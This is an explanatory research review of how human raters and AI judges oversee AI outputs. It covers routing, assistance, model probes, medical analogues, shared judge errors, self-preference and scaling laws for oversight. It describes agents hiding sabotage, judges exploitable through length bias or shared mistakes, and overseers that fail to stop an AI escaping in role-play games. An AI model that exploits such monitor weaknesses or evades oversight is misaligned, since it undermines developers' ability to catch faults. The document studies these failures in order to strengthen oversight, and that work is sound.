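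Good advice could still mislead people when it was split into subtasks. One FACTS question asks for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other Danes. Gemini's final answer was right, but raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three started from a different name that Gemini had filled in and ended with a different wrong director.

### Why routing gained so little

Shi and colleagues tried three ways of routing. The simplest took whichever answer had the higher confidence. Another asked people whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. The most elaborate used statistical models to predict, from both confidence scores, whether each judge was right. They applied these to 260 configurations, each pairing people with a model on one dataset, using one measure of confidence and one way of rescaling it. Even when they used the test results to pick the best routing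 rule for each configuration, the chosen rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two judges.

Comparing the rules with the better of the two judges is a demanding test, since a company may not know in advance which judge will be better. Across all the test items, the simplest rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, a small but statistically significant gain. The best of the three rules reached 68.0%, which was 11 points below the oracle's 79.1%.

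On SafeAgent, routing beat the AI but still failed this test. The simplest rule scored 79.3%, one point above Sonnet alone but more than five points below people alone. The best result was on FACTS, which showed real complementarity. People and Sonnet together scored 86.2%, compared with 80.4% for people alone and 81.2% for Sonnet alone. But Gemini alone scored 89.2% on the same questions, so a company could have done better still by switching models.

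Better calibration didn't solve the problem. After rescaling, the models' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 4 to 9 points when the researchers pooled all the datasets, but the gap was still 14 to 18 points within single datasets. For example, a model might report 80% confidence on every item in two equally large datasets and be right on 95% of one and 65% of the other. It would be perfectly calibrated overall but off by 15 points on each dataset. A company that monitors one kind of task would face the larger error. Better calibration also doesn't improve discrimination by itself.

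Gemini's confidence carried too little information for the routers to recover most of the 418 test items that people got right and Gemini got wrong. The simplest rule recovered 86 but must also have lost about 60 of Gemini's right answers. The threshold rule used the AI on 98% of items and recovered 15. The most elaborate rule learned to use the AI every time and recovered none. A router trained to maximize average accuracy may well learn that the safest policy is never to consult people.

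Whether Sonnet's low confidence was a good reason to ask a person also depended on the task. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these items, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times on CulturalBench. On BBEH-Safety, people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times.

The more serious problem was that on unsafe SafeAgent tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times while the three raters all gave the right one. The simplest rule broke such ties in the AI's favor and lost 39 human corrections. Breaking ties in favor of refusing would have recovered all 39, but would also have caused some needless refusals. Shi and colleagues didn't test this, but it suggests that a router for safety tasks should account for which mistake is worse, as well as who is more likely to be right.

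The researchers also tested a router that ignored confidence and used only the question. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, followed written rules about where people had done better in the first project, such as recognizing everyday fraud. The router averaged about one point below AI alone, a difference too small to be significant across eight datasets. The rules were also hard to apply consistently. When the researchers added examples to the instructions, the model changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles, describing the same puzzle as mechanical work when it chose people and as formal reasoning when it chose AI.

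This router and the simplest confidence rule missed many of the same corrections. On the two deception datasets and SafeAgent, which cover the tasks that matter most for oversight, about 59% of the items that only people got right were missed by both methods. On the other five datasets, the share was only 3 or 4%.

Combining assistance with routing slightly lowered accuracy. A router already uses the AI's answer on most items, so the raters' gains where the AI is right mostly disappear, while their losses where it is wrong partly remain. After routing, these losses were 7.2 points with listed answers and 1.7 with subtasks, though the smaller loss could be chance. Raters with subtasks were also more confident than those working alone, so the router chose them more often. Their combined accuracy was half a point lower, which could also be chance.

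### Signals from inside the model

A model's answers may hide information that its internal workings reveal. Companies rarely give outsiders access to these, so the researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose internals they could read. They tried four methods:

- A probe, which is a simple classifier, read the model's internal activity as it finished an answer and predicted whether the answer was right.
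- Confidence LoRA added a small set of trainable weights to the model, which learned to predict from the question, the reasoning and the answer whether the answer was right.
- SWAG-LoRA drew many slightly different versions of such added weights and measured how uncertain their combined prediction was.
- Another probe read only the question and predicted whether a person would do better than the AI.

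None of the methods consistently beat the better of the two judges. Confidence LoRA did so on four of the eight datasets, the simple answer probe and the question-only probe on two each, and SWAG-LoRA on one. The largest margin was nine puzzles out of 238. The question-only probe had learned from examples showing who was right, which is exactly what a router has to predict. It still sent 95.8% of items to people and got only 13 more answers right than always asking them would have. Qwen was weak, scoring only 8% on FACTS, so always asking people was a much better policy than it would be with Sonnet.

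Confidence LoRA looked better in a separate test on items from the first project. Its AUROC on two deception datasets averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the usual method of asking the model five times and counting agreement, and it needed only a fifth of the computing. The advantage was clearest where the model often repeated the same answer. On SHADE-Arena, Qwen gave five identical answers on 62% of the items, so counting agreement could not distinguish right from wrong among them. Confidence LoRA's AUROC on SHADE-Arena was 0.67, compared with 0.56 for counting.

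This is the most encouraging result on routing in the study, because no confidence measure in the first project exceeded 0.52 on deception. However, it comes from one small model and two datasets, and the first project tested a different model. There was also room to improve, since a hypothetical predictor given whether each of Qwen's other four answers was right would have averaged 0.85 on the same two datasets.

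A router also needs an estimate of when the person is likely to be right, but almost every signal in the study concerned the AI. The researchers trained a predictor of human accuracy, which reached an AUROC of 0.61, somewhat better than guessing. Predicting human accuracy may deserve more attention than finding another way to measure the AI's uncertainty.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

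The findings on assistance are the least secure part of the study. The researchers recruited separately for each condition, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters at random. Better or more careful raters may have ended up in one group, so Shi and colleagues report the differences without claiming that assistance caused them.

The number of raters matters here as well as the number of ratings. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgments on SafeAgent, about 175 each, while 43 people worked with subtasks. If those 11 were unusually cautious, assistance would seem to have made raters too permissive. The largest gain in the study depends on the only 13 people who did Diff-Aware alone. But accuracy where the AI was wrong fell by similar amounts under both methods, and the earlier experiments had already found signs of over-reliance, so chance differences between groups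 probably can't explain the whole pattern.

The study also doesn't show which method of assistance is better. Sonnet always produced the listed answers and Gemini always ran the subtasks, because the budget didn't cover trying both models with both methods. Any difference in results between the methods could therefore be due to the models.

A data-processing error nearly produced a false result on CulturalBench. The dataset asks for four true-or-false answers, and the first version of the software discarded any reply that wasn't in exactly the right format. This removed 25.8% of the unassisted ratings but almost none of those with subtasks, where the interface controlled the format. Until the researchers found the error, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks. They had already caught the unequal panel sizes on FACTS. Each error was large enough to change the conclusion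 about how assisted and unassisted people compared.

Some of the answer keys are doubtful too. Raters on Attune didn't see the earlier conversation that the original participants had in mind when they chose a reply. In one item, both models and all the assisted raters marked down a reply for mentioning a movie unprompted, but the user may well have mentioned it earlier. The researchers also read a SHADE-Arena record in which assisted raters had seemed to follow a wrong verdict of "suspicious", and found that the agent had leaked data. The key seems to record whether the sabotage succeeded, a problem that also affected the first project.

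Outsiders can't settle these questions themselves because the researchers have withheld the ratings, the routing code and the trained models. The researchers say they withheld both the ratings and the code to protect the raters' anonymity. That is a reasonable concern about the ratings, though replacing the identifiers with random numbers might address much of it. It is a weaker reason for withholding the code.

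The researchers treated the raters poorly, though this does not make the study's numbers wrong. Besides having no ethics review or consent procedure, they did not tell raters how they would use their data or how to withdraw, and they stored raters' Prolific identifiers beside their answers.

### What the researchers want to try next

Their first suggestion for assistance is to show raters evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did. That method avoided over-reliance in the fact-checking experiment but gave experienced raters almost no further gain, so it may be more useful for preventing harm than for raising accuracy.

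They also suggest asking raters for their own judgment before showing them any advice. People who have committed to an answer may examine the AI's argument more critically, and a router could still use their first answer if the advice then misled them. In the October study, different people gave the assisted and unassisted answers to each item, so nobody could see how the same person's answer changed.

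Shi and colleagues want routing to use forms of learning to defer that account for how assistance changes people. They want to test new methods of assistance on the AI's confident but wrong answers, which a confidence threshold may never send to a person. They also recommend measuring time along with accuracy, because assistance sometimes made raters much slower without making them more accurate.

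The researchers don't claim that their results extend to the hardest case, an AI far more capable than its overseers. They suggest that such an AI might have to produce evidence, tests or small checkable steps so that people can assess answers they could never have found themselves. Small steps may not be enough, however. In the October study, Gemini's subtasks were small and checkable, but with most of them already filled in, raters often approved the AI's mistakes one step at a time.

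## Human–AI teams tested elsewhere: a meta-analysis, code review and medicine

Researchers unconnected to Sampura have often compared human–AI teams with people alone and AI alone, mostly on tasks unrelated to overseeing AI. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put such different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores:

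$$g \approx \frac{\text{team's average} - \text{average of the better party alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The pooled value was −0.23, with a 95% range from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team was at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores. MIT Sloan, the business school behind the work, notes that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better. A small part of the shortfall may be a statistical artifact, because choosing the higher scorer in each experiment favors whichever party got lucky. The teams did beat people working alone, so an employer who never tested the AI by itself would have considered the combination a success.

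### When the teams won

Teams tended to win when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. Two of the experiments show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust the AI or themselves. The designer Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, concludes more bluntly that people who perform poorly also supervise poorly.

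Nearly all of these experiments tested assistance, so they aren't evidence against routing. Jain and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as a reason to combine routing with assistance, using assistance only on the sentences where their AI fact-checker did worse than people.

Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference across the pooled experiments, but the type of task mattered. Teams showed performance losses on decision tasks and did significantly better at creating content, although far fewer experiments had tested content creation. Judging AI outputs is a decision task, so this result is discouraging for Sampura's first stage. Its planned last stage, in which people and AI would write specifications together, is closer to creating content.

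The AI systems in these experiments are old, and most were not language models. But better AI doesn't obviously improve the outlook for teams. As AI improves, it outperforms people on more tasks, and those are the kind of tasks where teams did worse than the AI alone. Newer experiments also haven't found that people became good at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the 2026 experiment on detailed advice, people mostly agreed with the AI more often.

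### An AI critic for code reviewers

OpenAI ran an early test much closer to Sampura's purpose. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code that another model had written. They hoped its criticism would help the people whose judgments are used to train models through RLHF.

To get code with known mistakes for training the critic, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had just found it. They then trained the critic by RLHF, with contractors comparing its reviews, so it could have learned to write reviews that merely impressed the contractors. The researchers had some protection against this because they knew where the inserted bugs were.

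Evaluators preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors paid for code review. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, even though most of that data wasn't code.

The critic's main weakness was inventing bugs. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented ones. Jain and colleagues conclude that the team could not exceed the AI's own performance. That is true of the number of bugs caught, but the overall result looks better when invented bugs are also counted. As a hypothetical example, suppose the critic reports 80 real bugs and 40 invented ones, and a reviewer removes 20 of the invented ones without losing any real ones. The share of correct reports rises from 67% to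 80%. In training, this would mean penalizing good code less often.

The division of labor may explain why this worked. A reviewer told that line 40 fails on an empty list can test that claim in a minute, whereas finding the fault unprompted means reading all the code. People remove false alarms more easily than they notice what the AI missed, and the team's results fit that pattern. Missed faults are the greater worry for a judge meant to catch sabotage, and the people seem to have helped little in finding them.

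### The Swedish mammography trial

Routing has gone much further in medicine, where a randomized trial included more than 100,000 women. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but these specialists are in short supply, according to Lund University. The trial tested whether AI could determine which mammograms needed two readers.

Software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara assigns each score to roughly a tenth of scans, so 100 scans would need about 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. In the trial's interim results, the cut was 44%.

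Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
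|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (larger or more advanced) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of non-luminal A types (usually more aggressive) | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result narrowly met that goal. The trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes zero change. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

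That rise needs some care, because it depends on how the researchers counted missed cancers. If $D$ is the number of cancers found at screening and $I$ the number of interval cancers, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{D}{D + I}$$

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without. At those sizes, the interval rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, and the sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 and 262. AI-supported reading therefore found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

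Most of those additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have appeared later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused any harm. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% because screening found 338 cancers. The improvement held for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which is reassuring because in-situ cancers are more often harmless. Only longer follow-up can show how much the women benefited.

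The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and at least one radiologist read every scan. The results are strong evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers with far fewer readings. They are not evidence of complementarity, because the trial had no AI-only group and the AI alone might have done worse, equally well or better.

The trial also cannot separate the effects of routing and assistance, because the women in the AI group got both. Removing the second reader from low-risk scans saves work but is very unlikely to find more cancers by itself. The extra detections presumably came from the marks on the scans or from the additional attention radiologists gave to high-scoring scans.

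### Handing uncertain cases to clinicians

An earlier study did compare a combination with AI alone. In *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a learning-to-defer system developed at Google for medical AI. It never looks at the scan, only at the AI's score $s$. In essence, it hands a case to a clinician whenever clinicians were right more often than the AI on past cases with that score:

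$$\Pr(H = 1 \mid s) > \Pr(A = 1 \mid s)$$

Unlike a simple confidence threshold, this rule leaves a doubtful case with the AI if clinicians usually get such cases wrong too.

On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than standard double reading while missing no more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers also tried it on chest X-rays for tuberculosis with five commercial AI systems. It achieved complementarity with only three of the five, reducing false positives by 5 to 15% compared with both AI alone and clinicians alone, without missing more cases.

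The researchers worked from old records, so no clinician knew that the AI had passed a case to them. A radiologist who sees only doubtful scans may become more skilled at reading them or start to suspect cancer too often. The Swedish trial captured such effects because its radiologists worked with the AI.

### Diagnosis by AI alone

AI is now so much better than individual physicians at difficult diagnoses that it is harder to see what combining the two would gain. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system that questions a simulated patient and orders tests. Earlier medical AI usually received all the facts at once. The new system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

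The researchers had described the method in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with access to the full case file supplies only what they ask for. In Microsoft's system, one model plays five doctors. One of them looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.

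In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% by itself and ordered tests costing $7,850 per case. One version of the panel was only slightly more accurate, at 79.9%, but cut the cost of tests to $2,397 per case. Another version, built for maximum accuracy, scored 85.5% at $7,184 per case.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the AI was right on 83% of the 304 complex cases. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, so denying them their usual resources would have made the AI's lead look considerably larger. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked individually, and Microsoft did not test teams of specialists.

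Microsoft did not test physicians working with the AI either. The scores still allow a rough estimate of what a router could gain if the AI's errors and the physicians' errors were independent:

| | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83% | 80% |
| Physician right | 36% | 47% |
| Only the physician right, if independent | 6% | 9% |
| Only the AI right, if independent | 53% | 42% |

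To avoid losing accuracy on the complex cases, a router would have to send the physician the cases only the physician gets right at nearly nine times the rate of those only the AI gets right. On the emergency cases, it would need about four and a half times the rate. The room for improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests, because cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for physicians too. A physician who saw the AI's reasoning might add more than a router could by choosing between separate answers, but the meta-analysis gives little reason for optimism when the AI is this far ahead.

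Microsoft's researchers also relied on an AI judge. Doctors can describe the same disease in different words, so Nori and colleagues had o3 compare each diagnosis with the published one, using a five-point scale that physicians had written. To check the judge, physicians scored 112 of the diagnoses themselves. They disagreed with it on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. Since o3 also powered the diagnostic system, it might have scored its own diagnoses too generously, but these disagreements show no sign of that. AI judging worked well here because the judge was given the right answer and only had to decide whether another answer meant the same thing.

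AI's lead is less consistent in other studies. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* that OpenAI's o1 found the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of early emergency-room cases. The researchers stress that the model worked from text alone, whereas clinicians also use images, sounds and a patient's manner (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients*, 2026). In another study, language models were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms (HealthDay, 2026). If that weakness persists, doctors may be most useful early in a case, when they need to identify possible causes.

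David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, told Michigan Public that it was still unclear how to introduce such a model into clinical work in ways that improve care. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with its system while physicians assess them separately. Researchers could then compare the two assessments of each patient and count how often only the physician was right, instead of assuming that the system's errors and the physicians' errors are independent.

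### Establishing the right answer

Doctors usually learn the right answer eventually, from evidence that doesn't depend on the judge being tested. A biopsy confirms a cancer, and many of the cancers that screening misses show up within two years as "interval cancers". The closest equivalent in AI oversight would be sabotage that a judge approved and someone later discovered. But if an agent hides its sabotage well, no one may ever discover it, so a low count of these cases wouldn't by itself show that the judge was good.

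This makes a system like CoDoC hard to transfer. It has to learn from past cases with known outcomes, and if both the person and the AI missed the sabotage in a case, its records would show that both got it right. A company could use experts' verdicts as the outcomes instead. The system would then learn who agrees with the experts, which is useful only while the experts are reliably better than the judges.

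Companies can get around part of the problem by planting faults, as OpenAI did with its inserted bugs, because they then know what the judge should find. But somebody has to think of each planted fault, and a judge that finds these may still miss faults nobody has imagined. McAleese and colleagues therefore also tested their critic on naturally occurring errors, and tests of human–AI judges should include such errors too.

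AI companies can test AI working alone more easily than hospitals can, because they already leave much of their checking to AI. Leaving some women's mammograms to AI alone would raise ethical problems. The companies could randomly assign outputs to an AI judge, to people or to a combination of the two, and have experts recheck a sample of what each approved. Such a trial would include an AI-only group, which the Swedish trial lacked.

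It would also need to be large. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 of the outputs an AI judge approves are harmful and that adding people cuts this to 1 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold, experts would have to recheck about 23,500 approved outputs from each group. At 15 minutes each, that is nearly 6,000 hours of expert time per group. Planting faults would reduce this number, but the results would then cover only the faults that people know how to plant.

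A company would also have to repeat the trial more often than a hospital would, because a model in training, unlike a tumor read by a radiologist, changes in response to its judge.

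## AI judges without humans

In all three experiments behind Sampura, AI alone was more accurate than people alone, and the best routed combinations added only 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points to the AI's score. A developer who skipped the human raters would have lost those points but avoided nearly all of the cost and delay.

### The case for leaving people out

A judge model can compare two answers, and its choice then serves as training data in place of a human rater's. It can also check a single answer against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "contains no commas". *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) calls AI judging the standard way to assess model outputs and notes that rubrics are increasingly used to reward models in training. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that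 developers who don't trust a single judge often use several and keep only the examples on which enough of them agree.

These arrangements are simpler than the methods researchers have proposed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also reports no research on how people could check AI work in bulk, for instance when AI systems write the programs and run the tests for new AI models. If nobody knows how people could keep up with that work, in practice it may go unchecked unless an AI judges it.

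Current models are good at picking the better of two answers on general tests. Hossain and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges, and each model chose correctly 91 to 93% of the time. But on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average fell to 71%, only 6 points above the average for much smaller open models. Some of that drop may come from pairs on which careful people would also disagree, but a high score on a general test is a poor guide to how well a model judges safety.

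Bloomberg wrote that studies suggest AI can outperform people at spotting vulnerabilities in models, but it didn't name the studies. OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment offers partial support, since the critic caught more bugs than contractors paid for code review. But finding bugs in code is a different task from finding weaknesses in a model.

There is also evidence that people can make an AI's answers worse. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 192 people answer difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and an invented language with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while the people it helped were right 69% of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers brought their accuracy to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

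In a longer experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers and could check them online. Half also got research suggestions from the model, which gave them no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an influential 2022 experiment in which people talking to a model had beaten both the model and unaided people. On its factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who exchanged none did best. This suggests that participants gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. With a much stronger model, they would approve whatever it says, and the company would be paying for human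 review that no longer checks the model.

### Mistakes that the judge and the model share

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the SPAR volunteers accept that AI oversight is often more effective than human oversight and easier to scale. They worry mainly that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors. An AI judge usually has no answer key, so it will probably mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer.

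Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They needed a measure of resemblance that allows for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no questions, the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

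where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time should match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

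Without an answer key, nine AI judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. The researchers knew how good the models were from their scores on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

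The correlation between a model's resemblance to a judge and the score that judge gave it averaged 0.84 across all the judges. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues can't establish that resemblance causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its capability.

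They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same on two large leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They looked at questions that both of two models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

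| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would choose those too. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but it is more worrying that agreement also rose with accuracy, even between models from different companies.

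Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, since it could give no credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong. Understating stronger models matters more for oversight, because a developer who trained a strong model against such a judge would reward the model for repeating the judge's mistakes.

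These models are old now, but the pattern persists in current ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, compared with 0.20 among five small open models that were right only 66% of the time. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ among $n$ judges into an effective number of independent ones:

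$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

It gives about 1.4 for the three leading models. Using different companies' models made almost no difference. Across the six leading models the researchers tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of pairs, and two judges each have an error rate of 8% when marked against it. If both judges are right on that 2%, both will be marked wrong there, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.23 even if their real mistakes are independent. To produce a correlation of 0.56 this way, the key would have to be wrong on nearly 5% of pairs, which would account for more than half of the judges' apparent errors. So the judges probably share at least some real mistakes.

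Shared errors also weaken the common practice of keeping only training examples on which several judges agree, because mistakes that all the judges make pass this filter.

### Judges marking their own answers

The overlap is greatest when a model judges its own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in the course of their work. The same eight models then each ranked all the answers from first to eighth, without being told who wrote them. To separate self-preference from good answers, the researchers compared the place a model gave its own answer with the average place the other seven gave that same answer. The average places below follow from the win rates and differences that they published:

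| Model | Place from itself | Place from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The differences between judges are not a fair ranking of bias, however, because some had less room to gain. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so it could gain only about one place, and it gained nearly that much.

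The judges favored their own answers slightly less when told who had written each one, so they were not simply responding to their own names. They may have been responding to a familiar style, or to medical claims they would have made themselves. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it's also possible that some judges were right about their own answers and the other seven were wrong.

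Panels of AI judges may also be biased toward longer answers. Averaged over all the judges, an answer ranked 1.31 places higher for each doubling of its length. If the longer answers were no better, adding judges would not correct the bias, and a model in training could exploit it.

Precise criteria don't remove self-preference either. Pombal and colleagues asked models whether programs would pass particular tests and then compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program it had written itself as one written by an unrelated model. It made few errors overall, though, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It probably misread some problems in the same way when writing the programs and when judging them. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to reorder a ranking of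 leading models.

The best counter-evidence comes from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers point out that when a judge assesses its own wrong answer, the question is one it found hard, so it may be guessing. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge preferred that one. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, that rate accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some bias remained, and the models they tested were mostly small and from 2024 or earlier.

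This mostly rules out the concern that judges favor an answer because it is their own. It does much less to show that they are safe to rely on, because a judge that approves a wrong answer does the same damage in training no matter who wrote it. An overseer's inability to recognize errors on questions it finds hard may be a more serious fault than favoring its own answers.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

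Companies will want to judge new models that are more capable than any judge they already trust. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as that gap grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated every model in both roles with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

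$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

so an overseer rated 400 points lower in the game itself wins about one time in eleven. The researchers then measured how a model's rating in each role rises with its general ability, for which they used a public chatbot leaderboard. From these trends they estimated the chance of overseeing a model that is 400 points ahead in general ability:

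| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The 51.7% result in debate is much the highest of any game, but it is hardly better than chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would win half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins.

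Engels and colleagues describe nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The estimates already assume the best number of steps. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each work 90% of the time would all work only 66% of the time if their failures were unrelated. But models that share blind spots could let the same fault through at every step.

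All the overseers in these games were AI models, but the results still seem to be a stronger argument against human judges than against AI ones. A company can replace an AI judge whenever it trains a better model, while people stay about the same. If an overseer and its opponent start out evenly matched and the opponent then gains 400 points in the game, an overseer that also gains 400 points still wins half the time, while one that doesn't improve wins 9% of the time.

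This argument assumes that a person has a single level of oversight ability, which falls behind AI at the same rate on every task. Engels and colleagues note that many of the backdoors in their code game were obvious to humans, although some of these fooled most of the AI overseers. A person can be far less capable than a model overall and still be good at noticing one kind of fault. But the people in Recchia's experiments seem to have deferred to the AI partly because they knew it was usually right, and a wider gap in capability would give people more reason to stop checking.

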